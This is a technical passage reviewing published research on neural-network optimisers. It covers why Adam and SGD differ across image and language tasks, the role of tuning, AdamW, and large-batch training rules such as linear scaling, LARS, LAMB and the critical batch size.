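Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 with five optimisers: SGD without momentum, SGD with a momentum of 0.9, Adam, Adagrad and RMSProp. The last three are "adaptive", meaning they give each weight its own step size. RMSProp is roughly Adam without the running average of the gradient.

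They tuned all five optimisers in the same way, trying at least five learning rates for each and extending the range whenever the best one was at its edge. They also tuned how the learning rate fell during training. They left everything else, including Adam's $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\epsilon$, at its default. CIFAR-10 has no separate validation set, so they picked the settings with the lowest training loss. They ran each experiment five times.

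SGD without momentum had the lowest test error, 7.65 ± 0.14%. The best adaptive method, RMSProp, had 9.60 ± 0.19%, and the gap between the two is about ten times the spread between runs. The adaptive methods were ahead early in training. From about epoch 50, SGD had the lower test error, although the adaptive methods still fitted the training images better. By epoch 100, SGD fitted the training images better too.

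The result looked general because SGD also did better on three text tasks, all with LSTMs (an older type of network that reads a sequence one element at a time). But the margins were smaller, and Adam was sometimes much faster. On one task, parsing the grammar of sentences, Adam reached its best score of 91.11 after 6 epochs. SGD took 18 epochs to match that and 31 to reach its own best, 91.24. Adam's speedup therefore depends on the target score, since it was three times as fast to 91.11 but never reached 91.2.

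Wilson and colleagues also built a problem on which adaptive methods must fail. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, with +1 somewhat more common, and the model predicts the label with a weighted sum of features. The first feature is the label itself, so a model needs only that feature. The next two features always equal 1. Every other feature is nonzero in only one example. Each positive example has one such feature and each negative example has five. A model can use these features to memorise the training set, but they don't help it classify new examples.

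Suppose there are six positive and four negative training examples, and training starts with all weights at zero. The first gradient for each feature is proportional to the sum of feature times label over the examples. That makes 10 for the label feature, 2 for each constant feature, and 1 or −1 for each private feature. SGD's first step follows these proportions, and the label feature ends up with most of the weight. Adaptive methods cancel the sizes and keep the signs, so all the weights grow at the same rate and end at +0.25 or −0.25. This fits the training set perfectly, since a positive example scores 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 1 and a negative one scores 0.25 × (−1 + 2 − 5) = −1. A new example, however, shares only the first three features with the training data:

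| | Weight on the label feature | Weight on each constant feature | Score of a new positive | Score of a new negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.93 | −0.58 |
| Adaptive methods | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The adaptive methods give every new example a positive score and so get all the negatives wrong, while SGD makes no mistakes. The problem is contrived, but it proves that two optimisers can both fit the training data exactly and still perform very differently on new data. That is a real possibility on CIFAR-10, but much less of a worry for a language model that sees most of its text once.

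### What more tuning changed

Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, argued that Wilson and colleagues had not tuned Adam enough. If one optimiser contains another as a special case, then with perfect tuning it can't do worse, because the tuner could always pick the settings that reproduce the simpler method. SGD with momentum contains SGD without it (set the momentum to zero). Less obviously, Adam contains SGD with momentum. Adam's step is $\eta\,\hat m/(\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon)$, and if $\epsilon$ is much larger than $\sqrt{\hat v}$, the denominator is practically constant:

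$$\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon} \;\approx\; \frac{\eta}{\epsilon}\,\hat m$$

After the first few dozen steps, the average $\hat m$ is SGD's running sum $u$ multiplied by $1-\beta_1$. So Adam with a large $\epsilon$ is SGD with a learning rate of $\eta(1-\beta_1)/\epsilon$. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\epsilon = 1{,}000$ and $\eta = 1{,}000$, it behaves like SGD with momentum 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1.

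A search near Adam's defaults of $\eta = 0.001$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ would not find those settings, so the argument is useful only if realistic tuning can reach them. Choi and colleagues tested this by tuning every setting of every optimiser with 10 to 100 trials per task. They searched over $\eta/\epsilon$ instead of $\eta$ because $\eta$ and $\epsilon$ have to rise together.

They then reran the VGG test with the original code. Under the original tuning protocol, they reproduced the original result, in which Adam and RMSProp did worse. When they also tuned the momentum and $\epsilon$, the four optimisers they compared reached nearly identical test errors. In their own training set-up, tuning the learning rate schedule removed the gap even without tuning $\epsilon$. They also reran a test from another benchmark, which trained an LSTM on the text of *War and Peace*. SGD without momentum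 had performed best in the original test, but with full tuning it came last and Adam came first.

This is strong evidence that the two-point gap on CIFAR-10 came from the tuning protocol, but weaker evidence that Adam works well on images. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Choi and colleagues got their best accuracy, 77.1%, with NAdam, a version of Adam that uses a slightly different form of momentum called Nesterov momentum. The best published result with standard image processing had been 76.5%, with SGD. But the NAdam result used an $\epsilon$ of 9,475. At that value, dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ has no real effect and NAdam is practically SGD with Nesterov momentum, so the gain must have come from the other settings.

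Adam's adaptive step sizes did speed up training on a transformer. Choi and colleagues trained one on a text dataset of about a billion words, and Adam reached the target loss in 60% of the steps that SGD with momentum needed. It needed 25% of the steps that SGD without momentum took to get the same final result. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-32, all optimisers were about equally fast and accurate. Someone relying on a well-tuned CIFAR-10 experiment would have seen no reason to avoid Adam, but would have wrongly concluded that the choice of optimiser hardly matters for transformers.

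### Fifteen optimisers on eight small problems

Small tests could still be useful if researchers ran enough of them. In *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020), Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig found more than a hundred optimisers in the literature and compared fifteen popular ones on eight problems. The problems included a small CNN on CIFAR-10, two larger CNNs on other small images, and a network that predicts the next character of *War and Peace*. They used four tuning budgets (the default settings, or 25, 50 or 75 random trials) and four learning rate schedules, and repeated the best settings with ten seeds. The benchmark took 53,760 training runs.

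Schmidt and colleagues found that no optimiser was best on every task. Adam was usually near the top, and none of the newer optimisers beat it consistently. Trying several optimisers with their default settings worked about as well as tuning a single one. They concluded that "there are now enough optimizers" and that many apparent differences between optimisers are no larger than the differences between repeated runs of one optimiser.

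Schmidt and colleagues did see patterns by type of problem. SGD with Nesterov momentum often beat Adam on image classification, while RMSProp came first on the character task. Tuning may again partly explain the image classification result. They tuned Adam's learning rate, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ but left $\epsilon$ fixed, and with $\epsilon$ fixed, Adam doesn't include SGD as a special case.

Schmidt and colleagues left ImageNet and transformers out of their benchmark because testing so many combinations on larger models would have taken too much compute. They warn that trying a few optimisers at their default settings might not work for transformers. Their finding that optimisers are roughly interchangeable therefore covers only the kind of problem on which SGD and Adam perform similarly anyway.

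### AdamW, from CIFAR-10 to GPT

Soon after Wilson's result, Loshchilov and Hutter offered another explanation for it. The common software libraries implemented weight decay only as a penalty added to the loss, which works in SGD but not properly in Adam. So Adam was compared with SGD without properly working weight decay, even on image tasks, where weight decay helps a lot.

In *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, Loshchilov and Hutter trained a 26-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs over a grid of learning rates and weight decay values. With Adam, adding an L2 penalty did not improve the best results. With AdamW, weight decay did improve them, and they were close to those of SGD. In runs of 1,800 epochs with a wider network, AdamW's test error was about 15% lower than Adam's in relative terms (as in a drop from 4.0% to 3.4%). They found the same improvement on a version of ImageNet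 shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. AdamW was also easier to tune, because the best weight decay depended less on the learning rate.

Loshchilov and Hutter had tested AdamW only on images and wrote that others needed to verify it on a wider range of tasks. Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI soon used it to train the first GPT, a transformer language model, in 2018. GPT-3 also used AdamW, with a weight decay of 0.1. According to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), AdamW has become the default in many deep learning frameworks.

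AdamW carried over from image networks to language models, but the size of its benefit and the reason for it probably did not. On CIFAR-10, its advantage was mainly better generalisation, with a lower test error at a similar training loss. A language model trained for about one pass over its data has little to gain from that. Zhao, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *Deconstructing What Makes a Good Optimizer for Autoregressive Language Models*, trained models with AdamW and set the weight decay to zero by default. When they varied it and several other secondary settings on a model with 150 million parameters, the loss improved by at most about 0.02. Much longer runs may benefit more. AdamW was still easy to carry over, because it needs no more computation per step than Adam and is identical to Adam when the weight decay $\lambda$ is zero.

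### How large the gap is on transformers, and where it sits

Zhao and colleagues compared SGD with Adam, Adafactor, Lion and Signum on language models of 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They trained each model on roughly 20 tokens per parameter, with batches of 256 sequences of 512 tokens. Adafactor and Lion need less memory than Adam. Signum averages the gradient like momentum and then uses only the sign of the average, so every weight moves by exactly $\eta$ at each step. After tuning, Adam and these three methods performed nearly the same at every size. SGD was clearly worse and more sensitive to its settings. Training four times as long didn't change this.

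Signum's success is a useful clue because Signum keeps so little of Adam. It does not track how large each weight's gradients have been, but like Adam, it takes steps whose size does not depend on the size of the gradient.

To find out which weights need their own step sizes, Zhao and colleagues gave each layer a single step size, based on the average size of its gradients. This worked badly until they gave each token its own step size in the last layer, which turns the network's internal numbers into one score per token in the vocabulary. With that change, the method was almost as good as Adam. The tokens' step sizes differed by several orders of magnitude, while those of the other large weight matrices were very similar.

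They then trained nearly everything with SGD, keeping adaptive steps only for the last layer and the normalisation layers, which rescale each token's numbers. This nearly matched the version that was adaptive everywhere, though a small gap to full Adam remained. Using adaptive steps for the big matrices and SGD for the rest did not work. So most of a transformer's parameters can be trained without Adam, at least at this size.

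Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, repeated the hybrid experiment on a model with 50 million parameters and 1 billion tokens of text, tuning the momentum along with the learning rate:

| Layers trained with Adam (the rest with SGD) | Final training loss | Excess over Adam everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.995 | 8.5% |
| Normalisation | 3.962 | 7.6% |
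| Embedding (the first layer, with one list of numbers per token) | 3.891 | 5.6% |
| Last layer | 3.780 | 2.6% |
| Last layer and normalisation | 3.737 | 1.5% |
| All three | 3.719 | 1.0% |
| Every layer | 3.683 | 0 |

Using Adam only in the last layer closes 69% of the gap between SGD and Adam. Adam helps most in the last and first layers, the only two where each token has its own weights.

### Rare words

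This fits the explanation in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav et al., 2024). Zipf's law is a rule of thumb that the $k$-th most common word in a text has a frequency proportional to $1/k$. If that held exactly for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the ten most common would make up 24% of all text. The tokens beyond rank 1,000 would each be very rare but together make up 39%, so a model that learns them slowly will have a high average loss. In a problem with only two classes split 99 to 1, by contrast, slow progress on the rare class affects just 1% of the data.

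Kunstner and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 (an early OpenAI language model) on Wikipedia text and split the loss by word frequency. Adam made progress on all the groups, while SGD made little or none on the rarest words. They explain the difference with a deliberately simple model in which class $k$ has frequency $\pi_k$, one weight $w_k$, and the loss $\tfrac12 w_k^2$. The total loss is $\sum_k \pi_k \tfrac12 w_k^2$, and after $t$ steps of gradient descent

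$$w_k^{(t)} = (1-\eta\,\pi_k)^t\, w_k^{(0)}$$

With $\eta = 1/\pi_1$, the most common class reaches its optimum in one step. If $\eta$ is more than twice that, that class's weight overshoots further at every step and training diverges. So the most common class limits the learning rate for all the others. With $\eta = 1/\pi_1$, a class that is 1,000 times rarer still has 37% of its initial weight left after 1,000 steps. A method that uses only the sign of the gradient moves every weight by $\eta$ per step, whatever the value of $\pi_k$.

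If rare classes cause the gap, then adding them to an image dataset should create one, and Kunstner and colleagues tried this on several networks:

- They started with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with ten classes of about 5,000 pictures each, on which gradient descent and Adam both reached zero loss with a CNN. They then added about 10,000 new classes of five pictures each, made by stamping a kind of barcode into the corner of existing pictures. Gradient descent now made almost no progress on the new classes, which were half of the data, while Adam learned both halves.
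- For a ResNet-18, they took a subset of ImageNet in which class frequencies follow Zipf's law, and a uniform subset of similar size. SGD and Adam were about equal on the uniform subset, and SGD was slower on the other.
- A vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and processes them like tokens, showed the same pattern.

They also found that SGD improves when rare classes are given more weight in the loss. Random sampling isn't the cause, because the problem also appears when every step uses the whole dataset.

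These are good experiments because they change the data without changing the network. They also suggest that CIFAR-10 was such a poor guide because its ten classes are exactly equal in size. Even Wilson and colleagues' text task, based on *War and Peace*, involved predicting characters instead of words, and there are few distinct characters. But Kunstner and colleagues don't claim that rare classes are the only cause, and they note that one can construct imbalanced data on which gradient descent does fine.

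The 2026 experiments confirm that there are other causes. Chenxiang Zhang and colleagues trained a GPT on the human genome, reading it one letter at a time. This vocabulary has only five symbols, and the four that matter are about equally common, but SGD's final loss was still about 11% higher than Adam's. It was about 20% higher on a task that has no classes, predicting a chemical property of molecules.

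They also repeated Kunstner's test with a vision transformer and imbalanced ImageNet classes. With the original recipe, they found a clear gap of 0.183 in training loss between Adam and SGD. Then they modernised the network and clipped the gradients, scaling down any whose overall size exceeded a limit. The gap shrank by 93%, to 0.012, although the classes were as imbalanced as before. Rare classes can evidently slow SGD, but how much depends on the rest of the recipe.

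### Uneven curvature

A second explanation concerns the network rather than the data. The largest usable learning rate for a weight depends on curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes as the weight moves. The Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss, describes curvature in full, and its eigenvalues give the curvature along different directions. If some parts of a network are much more sharply curved than others, a single learning rate will be too large for the sharply curved parts or too small for the rest.

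Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Why Transformers Need Adam*, first compared the eigenvalues of whole networks and found no important difference between CNNs and transformers. They then looked at each block of weights separately, for example one convolution layer or one of the matrices inside attention. In CNNs, the blocks had similar distributions of eigenvalues, and in transformers they differed a lot. The table shows the average distance between the distributions of two blocks, in the units of the paper, for untrained networks and one pre-trained one:

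| Network | Average distance between blocks |
|---|---|
| VGG-16 and ResNet-18 | about 0.1 |
| GPT-2, already pre-trained | 19 |
| MLP-Mixer (an image network without convolution or attention) | 35 |
| BERT (a text transformer) | 53 |
| GPT-2, untrained | 83 |
| ViT-base (a vision transformer) | 286 |

SGD did about as well as Adam on the two CNNs and worse on the other models, and the gap was wider where the distance was larger. When Yushun Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the pre-trained GPT-2, SGD was slower than Adam but reached a similar loss. To test whether unequal layers cause the gap, they multiplied each layer of a simple four-layer network by a constant to make the layers more unequal. SGD fell further behind Adam as the differences grew.

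Vision transformers are a problem for this account. ViT-base has by far the largest distance in the table, so SGD should do worst there. It did do much worse than Adam in Yushun Zhang's own ImageNet experiments, but Kunstner and colleagues found the two about equal on a vision transformer with ordinary ImageNet classes. Chenxiang Zhang's group trained a modernised vision transformer for one epoch on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection with some 19,000 usable classes, and SGD ended with a loss 12% lower than Adam's. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the networks and recipes differ. But ImageNet-21K also has a heavy-tailed class distribution, so SGD did better in a setting where Adam should have done better under both explanations.

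Zhao's hybrid experiments also fit poorly with this explanation. If differences between the attention matrices were the main obstacle, one would expect those matrices to need different step sizes, but they mostly didn't.

Uneven curvature alone is not enough to make Adam useful, because Adam can only rescale individual weights. If the loss forms a long, narrow valley parallel to one of the weight axes, rescaling can make it round, but it does much less when the valley runs diagonally, so that the best value of one weight depends on another. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) reports that Adam does worse than gradient descent on simple random quadratic problems and improves steadily as the Hessian gets closer to diagonal.

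### Batch size

Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) found in *Is your batch size the problem?* that well-tuned SGD with momentum does about as well as Adam on language models if the batches are small. Word frequencies and the network's architecture don't change with the batch size, so neither can fully explain Adam's advantage on language models.

In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 30 million parameters on 600 million tokens. They used batches of 1 to 4,096 sequences and tuned each optimiser separately for each batch size. With a batch size of one, SGD without momentum performed nearly as well as Adam, Adafactor and Muon. All four got worse as the batches grew, and SGD got worse fastest.

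Earlier studies had found that Adam itself does badly with small batches. Marek and colleagues traced this to $\beta_2$, which sets how long Adam remembers past squared gradients. At $\beta_2 = 0.95$ a gradient's influence halves every 13.5 steps, which is a lot of text with large batches and very little with small ones. They propose keeping the memory constant in tokens. To go from a batch size of $B$ to $B^*$, one sets

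$$\beta_2^* = \beta_2^{\,B^*/B}$$

When the batch size drops from 512 sequences to one, this correction raises Adam's β2 from 0.95 to 0.9999. With it, small batches worked as well as large ones in a setup where another researcher had found them to be worse.

Marek and colleagues found that SGD with a batch size of one matched AdamW with a batch size of 512 on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. But they tried four learning rates for SGD and took AdamW's settings from GPT-3 without tuning them, so the comparison may have favored SGD. When they tuned both learning rates on a model with 124 million parameters, SGD did slightly worse. Small batches therefore remove most of the gap between SGD and AdamW, though perhaps not all of it.

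Kunstner's simple model suggests why small batches help. For a fixed amount of text, a batch 512 times smaller allows 512 times as many steps. The class that still had 37% of its weight left after 1,000 steps would have practically none left after 512,000 steps at the same learning rate. Real gradients from small batches are noisy, which would force a lower learning rate, so the true benefit is smaller. But in a model that includes noise, Srećković and colleagues still found that SGD's early progress depends mainly on the number of steps, while sign-based methods also benefit from larger batches, up to a point. If this is right, batch size is compatible with the other two explanations. Rare words and uneven curvature make some weights slow to train, and the number of steps determines whether SGD runs long enough to train them anyway.

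SGD is still impractical for the largest models. A chip needs at least several hundred tokens at a time to work efficiently, and Marek and colleagues note that on a large cluster this can add up to many millions of tokens per batch. If DeepSeek had trained V4-Pro on single sequences of 4,096 tokens, its 33 trillion tokens would have taken 8 billion sequential steps, or about 25 years at a tenth of a second per step.

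### Changing a ResNet-50 until Adam wins

Chenxiang Zhang and colleagues varied the batch size in all their settings, which covered text, images, genomes and molecules. In nearly all of them, SGD was better with small batches and Adam with large ones, but the batch size at which Adam overtook SGD varied widely. It was largest on images, whatever the network. Two exceptions were the genome data, where Adam was better even with a batch size of one, and ImageNet-21K with a ResNet-50, where SGD was better even at 65,536.

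They offer a theory for this, based on guarantees for simplified versions of SGD with clipping and Adam. For a simple quadratic loss with $d$ weights, the outcome depends on $r$, the sum of all the curvatures divided by the largest one. If only a few directions are steep, $r$ is small, and the Adam-like method has the better guarantee either at every batch size or above a certain batch size. If $r$ exceeds about $d^{1/3}$, which is 100 for a million weights, the SGD-like method has the better guarantee at every batch size. The theory allows for all three patterns in the experiments, but it has not yet predicted any of them, because they match networks to its cases by looking at which optimiser won.

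Their most informative experiment for judging ResNet-50 as a test network keeps the data and the batch size (1,024) fixed and changes the network step by step. It starts from ResNet-50 and moves towards ConvNeXt, a newer CNN that borrows design choices from transformers. Each version trained for one epoch on ImageNet-21K:

| Network | Training loss with Adam | Training loss with SGD | Better optimiser |
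|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.133 | 5.337 | SGD, by 13.0% |
| + layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation | 7.725 | 7.162 | SGD, by 7.3% |
| + GeLU, a smoother way of suppressing negative values | 6.275 | 6.306 | Adam, by 0.5% |
| + depthwise convolutions, which filter each channel separately | 6.071 | 6.791 | Adam, by 11.9% |
| ConvNeXt | 5.955 | 6.880 | Adam, by 15.5% |

All five are convolutional networks trained on the same pictures. If ConvNeXt had been the standard test network in 2017, image experiments might well have favoured Adam. (The lowest loss in the table still belongs to the oldest combination, ResNet-50 with SGD, so the newer designs are not simply better.)

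The number of passes over the data also matters. In a final experiment, Chenxiang Zhang's group trained a GPT with 50 million parameters on two datasets. With 80 passes over 10 million tokens of children's stories, SGD was slower than Adam but also brought the training loss down to almost zero. With a single pass over 1 billion tokens of web text, SGD never caught up. CIFAR-10 training is like the first case. After dozens of passes over 50,000 pictures, both optimisers have usually fitted the training set, so their final accuracy doesn't show which one fitted it faster.

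## Training ResNet-50 on ImageNet in an hour, and rules for large batches

Training steps must run in sequence because each step starts from the weights the previous one produced. Within a step, however, chips can share the work through data parallelism. A batch's gradient is an average over its examples, so each chip can process part of the batch before the results are averaged. But if 256 GPUs shared a batch of 256 images, each would get one image and spend most of its time exchanging gradients. Using more chips efficiently requires larger batches, which save time only if they reduce the number of steps. *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (Shallue, Lee and colleagues, 2018) notes that on some large systems the time per step is almost constant over a range of batch sizes. Training time then depends only on the number of steps.

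### The linear scaling rule

Goyal, Dollár and colleagues at Facebook (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet in one hour, using 8,192 images per batch on 256 P100 GPUs. With the usual 256 images per batch, training took 29 hours on eight of the same GPUs, so 32 times as many GPUs made training 29 times faster. The ImageNet error was 23.74% with the large batch and 23.60% with the small one, averaged over five runs each. Both versions trained for 90 epochs, so they used the same data and the same amount of computation, but the number of steps fell from about 450,000 to 14,000.

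Their main tool was the linear scaling rule: when the batch size grows by a factor of $k$, multiply the learning rate by $k$ too. To see why this could work, compare $k$ small steps with one large step on the same images. Write $g_j(\theta)$ for the gradient of small batch $j$ at weights $\theta$, and leave out momentum:

$$\text{small: } \theta_{t+k} = \theta_t - \eta\sum_{j<k} g_j(\theta_{t+j}) \qquad \text{large: } \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta'\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j<k} g_j(\theta_t)$$

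If the gradients hardly change over those $k$ steps, the two results are the same when $\eta' = k\eta$. For a batch 32 times as large, the learning rate rises from 0.1 to 3.2.

The older alternative is the square-root rule, which multiplies the learning rate by $\sqrt{k}$ when the batch size is multiplied by $k$. The random error in a batch's gradient shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$, so this rule keeps the random part of each step the same size.

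The linear rule's assumption fails at the start of training, when the weights and gradients change quickly. Goyal and colleagues therefore raised the learning rate gradually from 0.1 to 3.2 over the first five epochs. Both the rule and the warm-up turned out to be necessary:

| Batch size | Learning rate | Warm-up | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.1 | none | 23.60 ± 0.12% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 (linear rule) | gradual | 23.74 ± 0.09% |
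| 8,192 | 3.2 | none | 24.84 ± 0.37% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 | five epochs at 0.1, then a jump | 25.88 ± 0.56% |
| 8,192 | 0.57 (square-root rule) | gradual | 26.22 ± 0.03% |
| 8,192 | 0.1 (unchanged) | none | 41.67 ± 0.10% |

A larger batch would have changed what batch normalisation computes, and therefore the problem being solved, so the group normalised over the 32 images on each GPU. They also initialised each residual block to pass its input through unchanged, which lowered the large-batch error from 24.11% to 23.74%.

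The rule stopped working soon after the batch size passed 8,192 images. At 16,384 the error was 24.79%, and beyond 65,536 training diverged. Using a larger version of ImageNet, with 6.8 million images, did not noticeably change the batch size at which the rule failed. But all these runs lasted 90 epochs and used the learning rate given by the rule, so they show the limits of this recipe and not of large batches in general.

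The result carried over to another vision task. Goyal and colleagues used their trained networks as the starting point for Mask R-CNN, a system that finds and outlines objects in pictures. Mask R-CNN worked equally well whether the ResNet-50 had trained with 256 or 8,192 images per batch. The linear rule also held for training Mask R-CNN itself, though only for batches of 2 to 16 images.

Akiba and Suzuki (2017), in *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD*, soon cut the time further to 15 minutes, using 1,024 GPUs and batches of about 32,000. They call their 74.9% accuracy comparable, but Goyal's one-hour run had reached 76.3%.

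### LARS and LAMB

*Large Batch Training of Convolutional Networks* (You, Gitman and Ginsburg, 2017) found that the linear rule with warm-up did not work on AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet competition winner. Its accuracy fell from about 58% to 44.8% with batches of 8,192. Batch normalisation recovered most of the lost accuracy.

They traced the problem to differences between layers. After one step of training, the weights of the first convolutional layer were about 6 times as large as their gradient (measuring size as the square root of the sum of squares). In the first fully connected layer, the ratio was 1,345. A learning rate that suits the second layer can therefore change the first one by more than its own size. Their optimiser, LARS, adjusts for this layer by layer. For a layer with weights $w$, gradient $g$ and weight decay $\lambda$, it computes

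$$u \leftarrow \mu u + \eta\, c\,\frac{\lVert w\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert + \lambda\lVert w\rVert}\,(g+\lambda w), \qquad w \leftarrow w - u$$

where $c$ is a small constant, such as 0.001. Apart from momentum and weight decay, every layer then moves by the same fraction of its own size, however large its gradient. With $c = 0.001$ and $\eta = 10$, that is 1% per step.

Using LARS, You, Gitman and Ginsburg trained ResNet-50 to 72.3% accuracy with batches of 32,000, against 73.0% with batches of 256, though they described this as "without loss in accuracy". The 73.0% baseline was weak, since Goyal's small-batch ResNet-50 had reached 76.4%, although with more varied cropping of the training images. They didn't run any other optimiser on ResNet-50 at the large batch sizes.

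LARS did badly on BERT, a transformer for text, so You, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Large Batch Optimization for Deep Learning*, applied the same idea to Adam. If $r$ is the step Adam would take before multiplying by the learning rate, their optimiser LAMB computes

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\phi(\lVert w\rVert)}{\lVert r+\lambda w\rVert}\,(r+\lambda w)$$

Here $\phi$ returns the size of the weights, kept between a lower and an upper limit. (OrScale, which did slightly better than Muon on CIFAR-10, is a descendant of this idea.)

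You, Li and colleagues used the LAMB optimiser to cut BERT's training time from three days to 76 minutes. Most of the speedup came from using 1,024 chips instead of 16, which requires an optimiser that still works with huge batches. They reported that AdamW did not. On BERT's standard test, a question-answering task, the original model scored 90.4. With batches of 16,384, AdamW scored only 88.1, while LAMB scored 91.3. They set LAMB's learning rate by the square-root rule and did not retune it as the batch grew.

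### Ordinary optimisers catch up

LARS became the standard optimizer for ResNet-50 in MLPerf, the industry contest for training speed. The rules allowed only LARS or SGD with momentum, and entrants competed to find the fastest settings for LARS. In *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check*, Nado, Shallue and colleagues (2021) were the first to put similar effort into tuning SGD with momentum.

The best LARS recipe reached the contest's target of 75.9% accuracy in 2,512 steps of 32,768 images, or 64 epochs. Nado and colleagues ran it 50 times and got a median accuracy of 75.97%, with 35 runs reaching the target. They then tuned SGD with Nesterov momentum for the same number of steps and got the same median, with 34 runs reaching the target.

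This took a long series of experiments. They copied several tricks from the LARS code, such as applying no weight decay to the batch normalisation parameters, and they say they probably could not have matched LARS without such tricks. The shape of the warm-up was also important. In the next table, they changed only this shape and left all other settings alone:

| Median accuracy over 50 runs | Learning rate rises linearly | Learning rate rises quadratically |
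|---|---|---|
| Nesterov momentum | 75.79% | 75.92% |
| LARS | 75.97% | 75.69% |

LARS is better by 0.18 points when both optimisers use the linear warm-up, but worse by 0.23 points when both use the quadratic one. The inventor of a new optimiser normally tunes the schedule for it, so such comparisons tend to favour the new optimiser.

LAMB's advantage on BERT also disappeared. With batches of 32,768 and the same number of steps, well-tuned Adam scored 91.58 and LAMB 91.48. LAMB had looked better partly because the Adam in the original BERT code lacked the correction for the first steps (the division by $1-\beta^t$), and an error in the schedule made the learning rate jump at the end of the warm-up. More than 3,000 copies of the BERT training code on GitHub had the same schedule error.

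Nado and colleagues removed the evidence that large batches need a special optimiser, but they don't claim that the older optimisers are better, since more tuning could improve either kind. They also trained ResNet-50 for more steps, 6,000 in total, with batches of 32,768, a simple cosine schedule and little tuning. Nesterov momentum reached 76.7%, LARS 76.9% and Adam up to 76.4%. So the difficulty at this batch size came mostly from requiring larger batches to use no more data than smaller ones.

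### The critical batch size

At some point, larger batches have to stop helping, because a perfectly accurate gradient is still only good for one step. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out roughly where this happens. Let $G$ be the true gradient (averaged over all possible examples), $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the gradients of single examples, and $H$ the Hessian. If the loss is roughly quadratic near the current weights, its expected value after one SGD step with batch size $B$ is

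$$L - \eta\,\lvert G\rvert^2 + \tfrac12\eta^2\left(G^\top H G + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma)}{B}\right)$$

The second term is the progress from moving downhill. The bracket is the cost of overshooting, part of which comes from noise and shrinks as the batch grows. The best learning rate and the progress it allows both follow the same curve:

$$\eta_{\text{best}} = \frac{\eta_{\max}}{1+B_{\text{noise}}/B}, \qquad \Delta L = \frac{\Delta L_{\max}}{1+B_{\text{noise}}/B}, \qquad B_{\text{noise}} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma)}{G^\top H G}$$

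One formula for the best learning rate gives both the linear scaling rule and its breakdown at large batch sizes. When the batch size $B$ is much smaller than the gradient noise scale $B_{\text{noise}}$, the best learning rate is proportional to $B$, which is the linear scaling rule. When $B$ is much larger than $B_{\text{noise}}$, the best learning rate and the progress per step stop growing.

Working with the Hessian takes a lot of computation, so McCandlish and colleagues mostly measured a simpler version that assumes equal curvature in all directions, $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/\lvert G\rvert^2$. This is the squared size of the noise in one example's gradient, divided by the squared size of the true gradient. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet it averaged about 30,000, so the noise in one image's gradient is about 170 times as large as the true gradient ($\sqrt{30{,}000}$). With a batch of 256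 the noise is 11 times as large, and with 8,192 it is about twice as large.

Over a whole run, the theory gives a trade-off between the number of steps $S$ and the number of examples $E$ needed to reach a given loss:

$$\left(\frac{S}{S_{\min}}-1\right)\left(\frac{E}{E_{\min}}-1\right)=1, \qquad B_{\text{crit}} = \frac{E_{\min}}{S_{\min}}$$

At the critical batch size $B_{\text{crit}}$, training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum amount of data. McCandlish and colleagues measured it by training at many batch sizes with a separately tuned learning rate for each, and the simple noise scale predicted it to within about a factor of ten. The last two columns below apply the trade-off formula to a batch that grows from 256 to 8,192:

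| Task | Critical batch size, early in training | Average over training | Reduction in steps | Increase in data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 | 300 images | 900 images | 4.1 times | 7.9 times |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 1,000 images | 15,000 images | 21 times | 1.5 times |
| LSTM on a billion words of text | 700 tokens | 100,000 tokens | 30 times | 1.1 times |

CIFAR-10 is therefore a poor test of large-batch training, because larger batches stop helping at a batch size of about a thousand images. The estimate in the ImageNet row is too pessimistic. Goyal's group cut the number of training steps by a factor of 32 with no extra data, and McCandlish and colleagues acknowledge that others had used batches of 64,000 efficiently. The theory is useful for order-of-magnitude estimates.

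The critical batch size grows during training because the true gradient shrinks while the noise stays about the same. A batch that is efficient late in training therefore wastes data early on.

### Language models

For language models, the critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of training data. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) varied data and model size separately and found that it grew with the data and hardly at all with the model. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) quotes the fitted formula, in tokens, for a run on $D$ tokens:

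$$B_{\text{crit}} \approx 22.9\, D^{0.47}$$

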